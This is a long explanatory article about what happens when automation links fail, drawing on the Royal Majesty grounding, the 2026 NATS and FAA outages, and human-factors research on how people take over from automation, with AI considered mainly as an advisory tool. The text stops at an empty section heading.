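# When automation links fail: how crews fall back on manual work and why AI is reduced to advice

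## What an automation link carries and what its loss takes away

An automation link carries data or commands between an automated system and the people or machines that depend on it. Examples include the radar feed to an air traffic controller's screen and the cable between a satellite receiver and a ship's autopilot. When a link breaks, the people who relied on it have to work from what they can see, hear, write down and remember, as London's air traffic controllers did when they lacked flight data on 8 September 2026. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such breakdowns for decades. Most of their evidence comes from autopilots, alarms and process control, which all predate today's AI, and whether a finding applies to AI is often a matter of judgement.

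On a ship's bridge at night, for example, the officer on watch navigates by an electronic chart. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the rules for this equipment in *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022). The system combines a chart database with positions from navigation sensors. It should show the ship's position continuously, reduce the officer's workload compared with paper, and have a backup. It should also be able to sound an alarm if the ship is heading too close to a depth line the officer has chosen as the limit of safe water. Suppose this ship also has an autopilot, and a company ashore runs an AI that studies the weather and sends course advice by satellite.

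### What passes over a link

The receiver sends position data every second or so. The AI ashore sends recommendations, such as a course further south to avoid a storm. The autopilot sends commands to the rudder.

People often confuse being informed with being in control. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the phrase "human in the loop" for encouraging this confusion, and so reassuring the public without describing what the human does. An information loop, as the paper uses the term, keeps a person informed and normally doesn't require them to act. In a control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to actuators, the motors and valves that move things. A recommendation takes the form of information, and nothing moves until the officer acts on it, but somebody or something has already made a choice in producing it.

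### How links fail

The most obvious failure is silence, when messages stop and either the position mark vanishes from the chart or an alarm reports that the receiver is off. If messages are delayed, they still arrive but are out of date. A ship making 18 knots covers three nautical miles in ten minutes, so a position ten minutes old is three miles wrong, though the mark on the screen may look normal. Corrupted messages arrive on time but contain false information. When the command path is lost, the officer can still see that the ship ought to turn, but the autopilot's orders no longer reach the rudder.

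One of these failures can turn into another. If the link goes silent and the chart keeps showing the last position it received, with no sign of its age, the silence appears on the screen as delayed data.

The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes standards for exchanging data between machines, specifies which checks catch which communication faults in industrial safety equipment. A receiving device can detect a lost message with a clock, because nothing came in time, or with a counter, because message 41 followed message 39. Only the clock catches a late message. Neither detects altered content, so the device also needs a check number that the sender computes from the message and the receiver computes again. When errors become too frequent, the device replaces real values with safe ones and sets a flag that other software can read.

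Missing data is easier to notice than false data. An officer can notice that no position has arrived for a minute without knowing where the ship is, but must compare a false position with something else to detect the error. A checksum can only detect changes made to a message in transit. If the receiver's position is wrong to begin with, the receiver still sends it with a valid checksum.

Something similar happened to the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*. On 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the shipping industry, describes the equipment on the bridge, and a companion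 letter (NTSB, 1997) describes how the failure began. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the satellite (GPS) receiver had separated far enough that the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading since the last known one. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch or to read the status bits that marked the positions as invalid. It stopped correcting for wind, current and sea, and an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship steadily off its track.

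The officers had little warning. The receiver, in a chart room behind the bridge console, sounded a one-second alarm and then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in very small letters. The installer had never connected the louder external alarm. The console display switched from satellite positions to estimated ones without any visible change. The NTSB still counted the officers' overreliance on the automation among the probable causes, along with poor training, poor design, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues that the ship was off course.

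The cable from the antenna stopped carrying a signal, but the receiver kept sending the autopilot plausible, wrong positions on time. The ship had a second receiver that could have exposed the error, using Loran-C, a radio navigation system with stations on shore. The NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened had the autopilot compared the two receivers' positions and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. The IMO's standard for integrated bridge systems calls for safeguards of this kind. Each part should report the age and validity of its essential information, and the bridge should have an alternative source for that information and identify the loss of either source.

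An officer can also make the comparison by eye. The Nautical Institute's *Cross-checking positions on ECDIS* describes taking the bearing of a charted object, such as a lighthouse, and drawing it on the chart as a line. The ship must be somewhere on that line. If the line passes close to the satellite position, it only partly confirms that position, because an error along the line would not show. A later bearing at roughly 90 degrees to the first checks for that error.

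Some experimental evidence suggests that false content does more harm than missing content. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people diagnose faults in a simulated process control task with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave wrong advice. People became slower and less accurate when the advice disappeared, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy far more.

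*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an important exception. Participants prescribed drugs with software that was supposed to warn them of mistakes. When it failed to produce the warnings, they missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no software. The two results are compatible because people notice a blank space where advice always appears, whereas a warning system is silent most of the time and its users read silence as "all clear". A ship's officer will soon notice the loss of a position feed that updates every second, but may not notice that a shallow-water alarm has failed until the ship needs it.

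Accidents and attacks can produce the same symptoms. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military work with AI by the National Academies, the US science advisory body, distinguishes obvious attacks on information, such as shutting down a trusted sensor, from subtle attacks on the integrity of the data. An attacker trying to run a ship aground would do better to falsify its reported position than to remove it.

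### Where the AI runs

The AI that gives course advice runs ashore, so the ship loses access to it when the satellite connection fails. The officer loses the advice and any analysis the ship no longer does itself. If the advice normally arrives at regular times, the officer can notice when it stops. But if the AI sends a message only when it recommends a change of course, the officer can't tell whether the connection has failed or the weather is good and no change is needed.

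An AI that runs on board keeps running when the link breaks, but it may lose its inputs and can go on producing output from old or false data. The autopilot of the *Royal Majesty*, a far simpler machine than a modern AI, did this. Systems that learn from data may well do the same. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) warns that a normally reliable medical system, given an input unlike those it was trained on, may make a confident wrong prediction instead of stopping safely, and that a busy clinician may then not question it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) adds that a fluent recommendation, above all from a large language model, makes readers less likely to work out an alternative. Both warnings come from medicine, so applying them to a ship's AI whose position feed has failed is an inference, though a small one.

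Many real systems will fall between these cases. A connection can fail in only one direction, so that the AI ashore still sends advice but no longer receives the ship's position. The officer then gets advice suited to a position the ship has already left. One remedy is for the AI to track the limits of its own performance and alert people when they need to step in. The National Academies listed this as a subject for research in 2022.

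### What the officer knows

The officer stands to lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, published this three-level definition in 1988. At the first level, the officer sees the position mark and the depths around it. At the second, the officer understands that the ship is two miles west of its planned track. At the third, the officer expects the ship to reach shallow water in forty minutes. Each level depends on the one below. The National Academies cite a later review in which Endsley found 47 studies, in various fields, where situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

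When the position link goes silent, the officer loses part of the first level of situation awareness and knows it. Corrupted data is worse in this respect, because the officer still seems to have all three levels. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* had a seemingly complete picture, but it placed the ship 17 miles from its true position.

Awareness can also fade while every link works. A person who has been watching automation do a task and has lost touch with its details is out of the loop. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, summarise earlier research in which attention drifts during long routine monitoring and a rare hazard then suddenly demands a great deal of mental effort. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, explains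 that people look less at a process that has been running reliably, so they are slow to notice a fault. They may then not understand it, partly because people remember poorly what they did not do themselves, and partly because much automation does not show what it is doing or why. Over time they may also lose the manual skill. The loop is mainly an information loop, as Wilson and colleagues point out, so an officer with full authority to turn the ship can still be out of it.

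### How much the machine was doing

When a link fails, how much work the officer must take over depends on how much of the task was automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual scheme, which divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On the bridge, the satellite receiver gathers information, and the chart analyses it to determine whether the ship is approaching shallow water. The AI ashore helps to choose an action by recommending a course, and the autopilot carries out the turn. A machine can do any of these stages while a person does the rest.

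The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does across all four stages. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, it rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages. An alarm that identifies the dangerous situation is more automated than one that only signals that something is wrong, and a system that also advises on the response is more automated still. Wickens gives the example of a cockpit collision warning device. At the low end, it displays all nearby aircraft. At higher degrees, it displays only the most threatening one or offers a choice such as "climb or turn left". At the high end, it decides that the aircraft should climb and sometimes flies the climb itself.

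A fault in an early stage spreads to the later ones. If the position feed fails, the chart analyses a false position, the AI recommends a course from it, and the autopilot may steer accordingly. If only the command path fails, the officer loses the last stage but can steer by hand, with good information about where to go.

That second case leaves the AI in an advisory role, in which it offers information or recommendations and a person decides and acts. An AI can also be designed for this role. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the 2022 report, lists roles for AI that range from decision-support tool to collaborator and coach. It finds general agreement among researchers that the human should be in charge, both because people are legally and morally accountable for what they do and because they work better when they are closely engaged in the task.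 An advisory AI doesn't need a command path, but it needs good data as much as any autopilot does.

Researchers and operators disagree about how far anyone should rely on the officer as the fallback. Most of the disagreement is about how fast people recover, how much work they can do by hand, how good their decisions are, and whether their skills last, all of which can be measured. Some argue that automation weakens its own fallback because the people who must take over have been out of the loop and out of practice. Others answer that trained crews cope with the loss of automation as long as they still have good information. Many designers would have the AI advise while people decide, so that the person who may have to take over is already making the decisions. Some would have the machine make itself safe without human help, as spacecraft do when they detect a fault and enter "safe mode".

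## How London's controllers worked without flight data on 8 September 2026

London Area Control directs aircraft over England and Wales, mostly those above 24,500 feet, and handles about 6,500 flights on a typical September day. Its controllers watch aircraft on radar and talk to pilots by radio. They also rely on an automation link to the National Airspace System (NAS), the computer system that keeps flight plans up to date. On Tuesday 8 September 2026, a software defect corrupted some of the data in the NAS and the link dropped. The controllers kept working by hand, with far fewer aircraft. In a preliminary report dated 16 September, NATS (2026), the company that runs the centre, attributes the failure to a defect in old, conventional software, and AI plays no part in its explanation.

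### A defect one millisecond wide

A blip on a radar screen does not show which flight it is, so each aircraft transmits an identification code, its "squawk", which the NAS uses to match the radar track to a flight plan. The NAS usually assigns these codes automatically, but at 10:00 that morning it received a manual request for one, according to Airways' *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect*. The request was valid and the flight plan was ordinary. While processing the request, the NAS received a higher-priority message and paused to handle it, as designed. When it resumed the request, the software defect made it produce corrupted output, which affected some later updates to the flight data.

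The failure could happen only if the message arrived during the roughly one millisecond when the software was partway through changing a value. Programmers call this a race condition. Testing often misses race conditions because the same inputs almost always give the right result, and NATS had never encountered this one before.

At 10:02 an error notification showed that the link between the NAS and London Area Control had dropped. It came back after 45 seconds. Engineers logged the event and found no hardware fault.

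### From the halt in departures to the evening

All departures from UK airports stopped at 12:45, according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a body that estimates the cost of large cyber and IT incidents. Its findings appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*. London Area Control lost the link at 13:32, according to the same timeline.

Sources disagree about whether NATS declared a major incident before or after it lost the link. The Cyber Monitoring Centre says NATS declared the incident and moved to manual procedures after the loss. But NATS records that its chief executive, Martin Rolfe, told senior officials at 13:25 that a major incident was underway, seven minutes before the loss. NATS is the better authority on its own decisions, although Airways points out that its timeline gives no time zone, so a mix-up between British Summer Time and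 GMT could in theory reverse the order. The decision to halt departures also supports NATS's account, since it was taken at 12:45 and can't have been caused by losing the link at 13:32. The controllers presumably had trouble with their flight data well before the link was lost for good.

NATS held its first call with airlines and airports at 13:40, and 14 more by Friday. At 15:25 it told the public that the fault was in its flight processing system, and at 16:40 that it had put in a fix and the system was starting to recover, as The Stack's *It's all gone absolutely NATS at British airports* reported at the time. Engineers made the repair under conditions set in advance, while controllers kept a limited service running.

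NATS announced at 19:34 that it was operating normally, according to The Business Times' *Air traffic control issue disrupts flights at major UK airports* (2026). Traffic restrictions had lasted about six hours. Disruption to passengers continued, and at 21:19 Heathrow said it would accept no more arrivals until Wednesday. Rolfe told Sky News that NATS did not yet know exactly what had gone wrong. Engineers had evidently restored the system without tracing the defect. This is common in computing, so the cause of a link's failure can remain unknown for days after the link is repaired.

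### Why the link disconnected itself

A protective function caused the London link to drop when it detected a serious error in the processing of flight data, whereas the cable on the *Royal Majesty* separated by accident. NATS describes the protective function as one of many layers of resilience, meant to keep a serious problem local. The NAS also feeds other control centres and several airports, so a problem could have spread to them.

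Such a design makes sense only if corrupted data are worse than none, and there is a strong case that they are in air traffic control. If the NAS matched a radar track to the wrong flight plan, the screen could show one flight's name beside another flight's position. A controller who wanted the aircraft at that position to turn would call the name on the label, and a different aircraft would turn. A missing label is a nuisance, but the controller can see that it is missing and ask. The mislabelling example is hypothetical, and NATS has not reported any mislabelled aircraft on 8 September.

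When the system disconnected, it made a hidden fault obvious. Wrong advice did more harm than missing advice in the process control experiment, which supports disconnecting.

Cutting the link blocked the corrupted updates, but it also blocked good ones, because the defect had corrupted only some of the data. A more selective filter would have kept more of the good data, but it would have had to recognise each corrupted record, and a corrupted record can look normal.

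The brief interruption at 10:02 suggests another weakness. A link that reconnects by itself after 45 seconds is ideal for a passing glitch on the line but less suited to an error that stays in the stored data, because the receiving system may take in the same bad data again. A short interruption also does not look very alarming to an engineer who finds the hardware sound. The halt in departures came two hours and 43 minutes after that warning.

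### What the controllers lost and what they kept

The controllers lost access to some live flight data. They also lost the automatic handover of aircraft between London Area Control and its neighbours in Britain and abroad. They kept radar and radio throughout, so they could still see the aircraft and speak to the pilots.

Radar gave the controllers most of the first level of situation awareness, since it showed where the aircraft were. Flight data matter more for the third level, projecting what comes next. Two aircraft on crossing paths may not be a problem if one is about to descend, but the controller has to know about the descent. Without flight data, the best source is the crew, who know their own route and cleared height. But asking them takes time on a frequency that every aircraft in the area shares.

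It helped that the controllers were already making the decisions. The software at London Area Control collects and displays flight data and passes messages to other units, while the controllers decide which aircraft should climb, turn or wait. In the four-stage scheme, they lost much of the machine's information gathering and analysis but still chose the actions, as they had all morning. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well people would cope if they had to take over from a system that had been making the decisions.

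NATS had also prepared for the loss. It says the fallback procedures were practised and that they, together with the training of its controllers and engineers, kept every aircraft safe. Prospect, the controllers' union, praised its members too for maintaining safety throughout. Both have an interest in saying so, but Ryanair and Wizz Air, which harshly criticised NATS the same day, complained of delays, cancellations and repeated failures, as one would expect if the manual work had been safe but slow.

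### A handover by voice

Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, with a controller responsible for the aircraft in each. An aircraft crossing England may pass through several sectors before entering another country's airspace. At each boundary, responsibility has to pass to the next controller, who needs to know about the aircraft before it arrives.

On an ordinary day, computers do most of this. Some minutes before an aircraft reaches the boundary, the sending centre's system transmits the flight's identity, height and expected crossing time to the receiving controller's screen. The two controllers need to talk only if one of them wants to change something.

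Without the link, people have to do the computers' part. The details vary from one pair of centres to another, but a manual handover to, say, a French centre usually runs as follows:

1. The London controller, or a colleague at the same desk, estimates from the radar when the aircraft will reach the boundary.
2. One of them telephones the French centre and reads out the flight's call sign, squawk, crossing point, time and height.
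3. The French controller writes the details down or types them in, reads them back, and accepts the aircraft or asks for a different height or time.
4. If the French controller wants a change, the London controller radios the pilot with a new instruction and listens to the pilot's readback.
5. Near the boundary, the London controller tells the pilot to switch to the French frequency. The pilot calls in, and the French controller finds the aircraft on radar and confirms its identity.

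Only the last step is routine when the link is working. The other steps are extra work, and if the aircraft speeds up or changes its route after the call, somebody has to ring again.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 aircraft an hour leave a sector for a neighbouring centre and that each requires a 40-second call. The calls then take up 20 minutes of every hour for someone at each end, so a fault in London can slow down a centre whose own computers are working. Halving the traffic would reduce the calls to ten minutes an hour.

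Fewer aircraft also make the rest of the job easier, by more than one might expect. A controller's main duty is to keep aircraft apart, and any two could come into conflict. Twelve aircraft make 66 pairs, while nine make 36, so removing a quarter of the aircraft removes almost half the pairs. Most pairs are never near each other, and controllers don't check them one by one, but the drop in possible conflicts helps explain why cutting traffic, or load shedding, frees attention so quickly for the telephone.

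### Where the traffic went

To reduce controllers' workload, NATS limited how many aircraft could enter each sector by slowing or stopping departures from airports in the UK and overseas. An aircraft can wait safely at the gate for hours, but in the air it must land before its fuel runs out.

This cut departures more than arrivals. Between noon and midnight, airlines cancelled 728 flights out of the UK (43%) and 549 flights in (29%), according to OAG's *Who Pays the Price of the Latest Air Traffic Control Failure?*. Aircraft kept landing while few took off, so the airports began to fill up, and controllers eventually had to divert inbound flights that were already in the air. The diversions added back some of the work that the cuts had saved controllers.

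NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, about 24% fewer than the roughly 8,000 forecast. The total includes a morning of normal traffic, so the 24% drop understates the effect of manual working and doesn't measure how much traffic a controller can handle by hand. More than 2,000 flights were delayed, diverted or cancelled.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost to the UK economy at about £33 million, with a modelled range of up to £42 million. It estimated that 450,000 passengers had flights cancelled or delayed by more than two hours. Nearly all of the cost fell on airlines and other organisations, and very little on NATS. Load shedding costs the provider little, which is probably good for safety, since controllers under strain should not hesitate over an airline's losses. But the provider also has less reason to examine those losses. An independent enquiry into an earlier failure, in December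 2014, found that NATS had no arrangements for estimating the effect on passengers and regarded this as the business of airports and airlines (CAA, *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014*, 2015).

Airlines can rearrange aircraft and crews more sensibly if they know whether a restriction will last one hour or six. The Cyber Monitoring Centre recommended examining whether earlier and more frequent estimates of how long restrictions would last, even uncertain ones, would have helped airlines more than waiting until NATS was sure. It also advised the industry to plan for restrictions that last much longer than the outage that caused them.

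### What investigators have still to establish

NATS promised a full investigation report within 60 days of the failure, by 7 November, but does not appear to have published one. In its preliminary report, NATS found no sign of an attack, no mistake by civil or military operators, and no connection with the flight-plan failure of August 2023. Its supplier had written a permanent fix, which NATS was still testing in September. Investigators had not yet worked out whether anything else in the system had made the defect more likely to cause a failure.

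The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, is conducting its own review, its second of a major NATS failure in three years. According to TimesLIVE's *UK to probe air traffic control glitch that grounded thousands of flights* (2026), the review will consider NATS's findings on the cause, assess the effect on consumers, scrutinise the plans for replacing critical systems, and check how well NATS carried out earlier recommendations. The controllers' manual work is not listed as a separate topic, so the review may add little to what NATS has already disclosed about it.

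Airlines, airports and others had until 23 November to send the CAA their views. According to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026), the transport secretary should receive an initial report by the end of January 2027 and a final one by 8 March. The CAA will also draw on a smaller failure at NATS's Prestwick centre in Scotland on 21 September, which probably led to the cancellation of 117 departures. NATS traced that failure to a network fault and found no connection with the 8 September defect.

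### When radar and radio fail too

On Friday 13 November 2026 radar and radio signals began cutting in and out on both primary and backup lines at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic in the United States, according to Global News' *Faulty router installation, fibre optic flaw caused U.S. ground stop, FAA says*. The London procedures could not have solved this problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. The halt lasted four hours, according to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill*.

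The trouble began at a communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas. On 21 October, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's network, tried to install a new router there and failed. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. "He ultimately forced it through," the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Messages then flooded the network through a backup copper line. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that older equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable.

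L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Both accounts include the same flood of messages, and the dispute is mainly about whether the installer or the equipment triggered it. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation on 2 December. *Delays and cancellations after US travel turbulence* (Besley, 2026) reported that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said neither a cyber attack nor a rogue AI appeared to have played a part.

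The London controllers had lost flight data but could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots. To hand over a flight manually, a controller needs radar to estimate when the aircraft will reach the boundary, a working line to call the next centre, and a radio to pass the pilot on. In the United States, the fault affected these basic tools. Practice with fallback procedures would have helped only a little there, because the procedures assume that the tools work.

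Intermittent signals are also harder to work with than signals that have stopped. A controller can move everyone off a radio frequency that has failed completely, but if it cuts in and out, the controller can't know whether a pilot will hear the next instruction. The controller then can't safely let two aircraft get into a position where one of them will need that instruction.

The American system had backups, but the flood of messages spread to them too. Spare lines protect against a cut cable, but not against a fault that can travel through the network to both the main line and the spare. London's radar and radio kept working because they evidently did not need the NAS, and that independence mattered more than the number of backups.

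About 3,500 aircraft were in the air over the United States when the trouble started. Controllers used the radar feeds and radio frequencies that still worked to land all of them safely. The FAA let no more take off, whereas NATS had been able to keep a reduced service going for six hours. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, though not all of them because of the halt.

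## The case that more automation makes takeover harder

The air traffic controllers in London and the United States had been directing aircraft themselves when their systems failed. Many operators do much less, such as the control room crew of a chemical plant, who may watch a computer hold temperatures and pressures steady for a whole shift and step in only when something goes wrong. According to an old and influential argument, such a crew will take over badly, and the more the machine has been doing, the worse the takeover will go.

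*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the argument its classic form. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mostly about process plants and partly about flight decks. She argued that a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that often comes with little support. Automating the easy parts of the work also makes the remaining parts harder for the operator.

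Automation mostly leaves operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. They usually take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they must act in unusual ways and ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation tends to have the opposite effect. Manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that operators of her day were coping thanks to skills they had learned before automation, which their successors would not have. An operator running the plant by hand also knows its current state, while one who has only been monitoring it must work that out during the emergency.

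Monitoring is also awkward because a company installs a computer to make certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. The operator cannot follow the calculations at the computer's speed and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is hard to see what standard the operator should apply. Bainbridge called such monitoring an impossible task. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

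In her five-page paper, she argues from other people's studies. Some of her points hardly need data, such as the point that a person who never intervenes gets no practice at it. But only an experiment can show whether someone who watches a machine notices a fault later than someone who steers it, and by 1983 the experimental results did not all agree.

### What puts people out of the loop

Boredom is the most familiar reason automation makes takeover harder. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Some managers make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but according to Bainbridge, people can write down numbers without noticing what they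 are.

Even an alert crew can trust automation too much. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* attributes over-trust to confidence in a machine that has rarely been wrong, whereas lapses of vigilance usually follow long periods of monitoring. Its example is a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one person on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. They relied on a warning system to alert them to such mistakes, and it failed to sound. Shorter shifts might reduce boredom, but they would do little to stop a crew from assuming that all is well because no alarm has sounded.

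People also take in less when they approve decisions than when they make them. Endsley and a colleague tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, either helped with the decisions or made them, leaving participants with different amounts of control. When the system failed, people who had lost situation awareness under automation took longer to decide by themselves. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that participants had gone from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answer. If the researchers were right, a better display would not fully solve the problem, because a person can look at the right information without thinking about it.

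Finally, automation can remove the signs that something is wrong. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may hide a fault by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until the fault is beyond control. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The crew did not realise what was happening, and when the autopilot stopped compensating, the jet fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pulling to one side. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, and the London link did so when it disconnected itself.

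In real accidents these causes are hard to separate. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, analyses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in which the automation correctly carried out the crew's instructions. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked "R" on their charts, and entered "R" in the flight computer. In the computer's database that letter stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew were busy and took more than a minute to notice. They then spent several minutes working out what the computer was doing, and kept descending as they turned back. They knew their altitude but apparently not how close they were to the mountains. Endsley also suspects fixation, in which people keep trying to make the automation work when they should fly by hand.

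### Steering and watching

Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, at the University of Illinois, ran the best-known experiments on whether watching a machine instead of controlling it makes people slower to notice a fault. Two earlier studies had conflicting results. In a 1969 study, people who only watched took two to five times as long to detect a change as people who steered. In a 1975 study of simulated landings, people noticed faults sooner, and missed fewer, when an autopilot was in control.

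Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, tested five student pilots on a task in which a cursor had to follow a moving target on a screen. In some trials the student steered the cursor with a stick. In others a simulated autopilot steered, adjusted to make errors about as large as that student's own. At unpredictable moments the controls changed so that the stick's position mainly set the cursor's acceleration instead of its speed. Steering then required more anticipation. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they did not, the controls went back to normal after six seconds.

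The students noticed changes much sooner when steering but missed more of them. In trials with no other task, they caught on average 48% of the changes while steering and 69% while watching. They gave slightly fewer false alarms while steering, and Wickens and Kessel judged steering only slightly less accurate on a measure that combines hits with false alarms. Even so, the experiment supports Bainbridge on speed but not on reliability.

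The explanation is that when the controls changed, a student who was steering had to move the stick differently and could feel this within a second or two. But those movements also kept the cursor closer to the target, which made the fault harder to see, so a student who missed the early change in feel had less to go on afterwards. The person watching the autopilot felt no change, but saw the error grow on the screen. Human operators seem able to mask a fault much as automatic controllers do.

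This also helps to explain the earlier disagreement. The 1969 study changed how the controls responded, so people steering could feel the difference. The 1975 study introduced a gradual drift off course, which required no new way of steering, so people could feel little through their hands. Extra workload was a poor explanation, because when Wickens and Kessel added a second task for the other hand, detection suffered about equally in both conditions.

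Their first experiment was weakened by using the same five students for both jobs, because while watching they could draw on what they had learned by steering. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens repeated it with eighteen men in separate groups. This time the men who steered were both faster and more accurate, and their overall advantage was about five times as large as before. Those who watched did no worse than the watchers in the first experiment, so the advantage grew because those who steered did better. The researchers suspected that switching between the two jobs had taught the earlier students to rely on their eyes when they should have relied on their hands.

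After three days, some of the men switched tasks. Those who had steered first were better at watching than men who were new to it. But men who watched in both halves of the experiment gained nothing from the first half, and those who went from watching to steering had at most a small advantage, which disappeared by the second day. Kessel and Wickens (1982) report in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* that skill transferred from controlling to monitoring but not the other way. This is probably the most troubling result in the series for a company that expects its staff to learn a plant by supervising its automation.

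The experiments used a joystick task with eighteen young men, which is very different from running a refinery, and they measured how people noticed faults, not how they recovered from them. But changes occurred about every thirty seconds, so the watchers had little time to grow bored or complacent. They were still slower to notice the changes, which suggests that the missing feedback matters even to an alert person.

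Automation may not always free people to attend to other things. In *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, Micalizzi and Wickens (1980) accept that some systems are too complex for anyone to control by hand, but they doubt that automation always reduces workload. Sometimes it only moves the effort from responding to perceiving and thinking, so an operator who looks idle may have little attention to spare.

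### Eighteen experiments together

By the 1990s, researchers had begun to compare different degrees of automation with each other as well as with manual work. Many hoped that a medium degree would work best, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the assumption that it would bring most of the benefits while keeping people in the loop. Individual experiments had mixed results, and most were too small to settle the question.

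In 2014, Wickens and three colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The researchers ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work ranked zero. This method cannot rank a system that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a late stage, but none of the experiments required that comparison.

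They then ranked the results and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. This statistic compares the versions in pairs. Tau is +1 if the more automated version ranks higher in every pair and −1 if it ranks lower in every pair. A value near zero means there is no consistent order.

Suppose an experiment tests manual work, an alarm, and an alarm with advice, and then switches the automation off. If people recover best after manual work and worst after the alarm with advice, recovery is worse with more automation in all three pairs, and tau is −1. The researchers counted two results as tied unless they differed significantly. If manual work and the plain alarm tie, and the alarm with advice is still the worst, tau is about −0.82.

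Averaged across the experiments, the results were as follows.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As automation increased, performance in normal running improved, but return-to-manual performance (how well people do the task by themselves after the automation has gone) fell. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the farther they fall". The link between automation and situation awareness was barely statistically significant, and the link with workload fell just short of significance. Of the eleven experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it declined with more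 automation, four found no effect, and two found that it improved.

The results behind the averages vary widely. In the 1995 navigation experiment, tau was −0.84 for both return-to-manual performance and situation awareness, which is about as strong as such results get. Kaber and Endsley's own later work was quite different. They had 30 students destroy coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached its centre, under ten divisions of labour between person and computer. Three times in a trial, the computer handed the whole job back without warning. According to the meta-analysis, an experiment by the same pair with the same kind of task found almost no relation between the degree of automation and recovery (tau 0.03), and awareness was better with more automation.

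Endsley reports that people recovered most slowly when the computer had been working through a queue of tasks set up in advance. This suggests that how much of the work the computer did may have mattered less than which part it did. A person who makes several choices at once and then waits may be about as far out of the loop as one who made none.

### Where the losses grow

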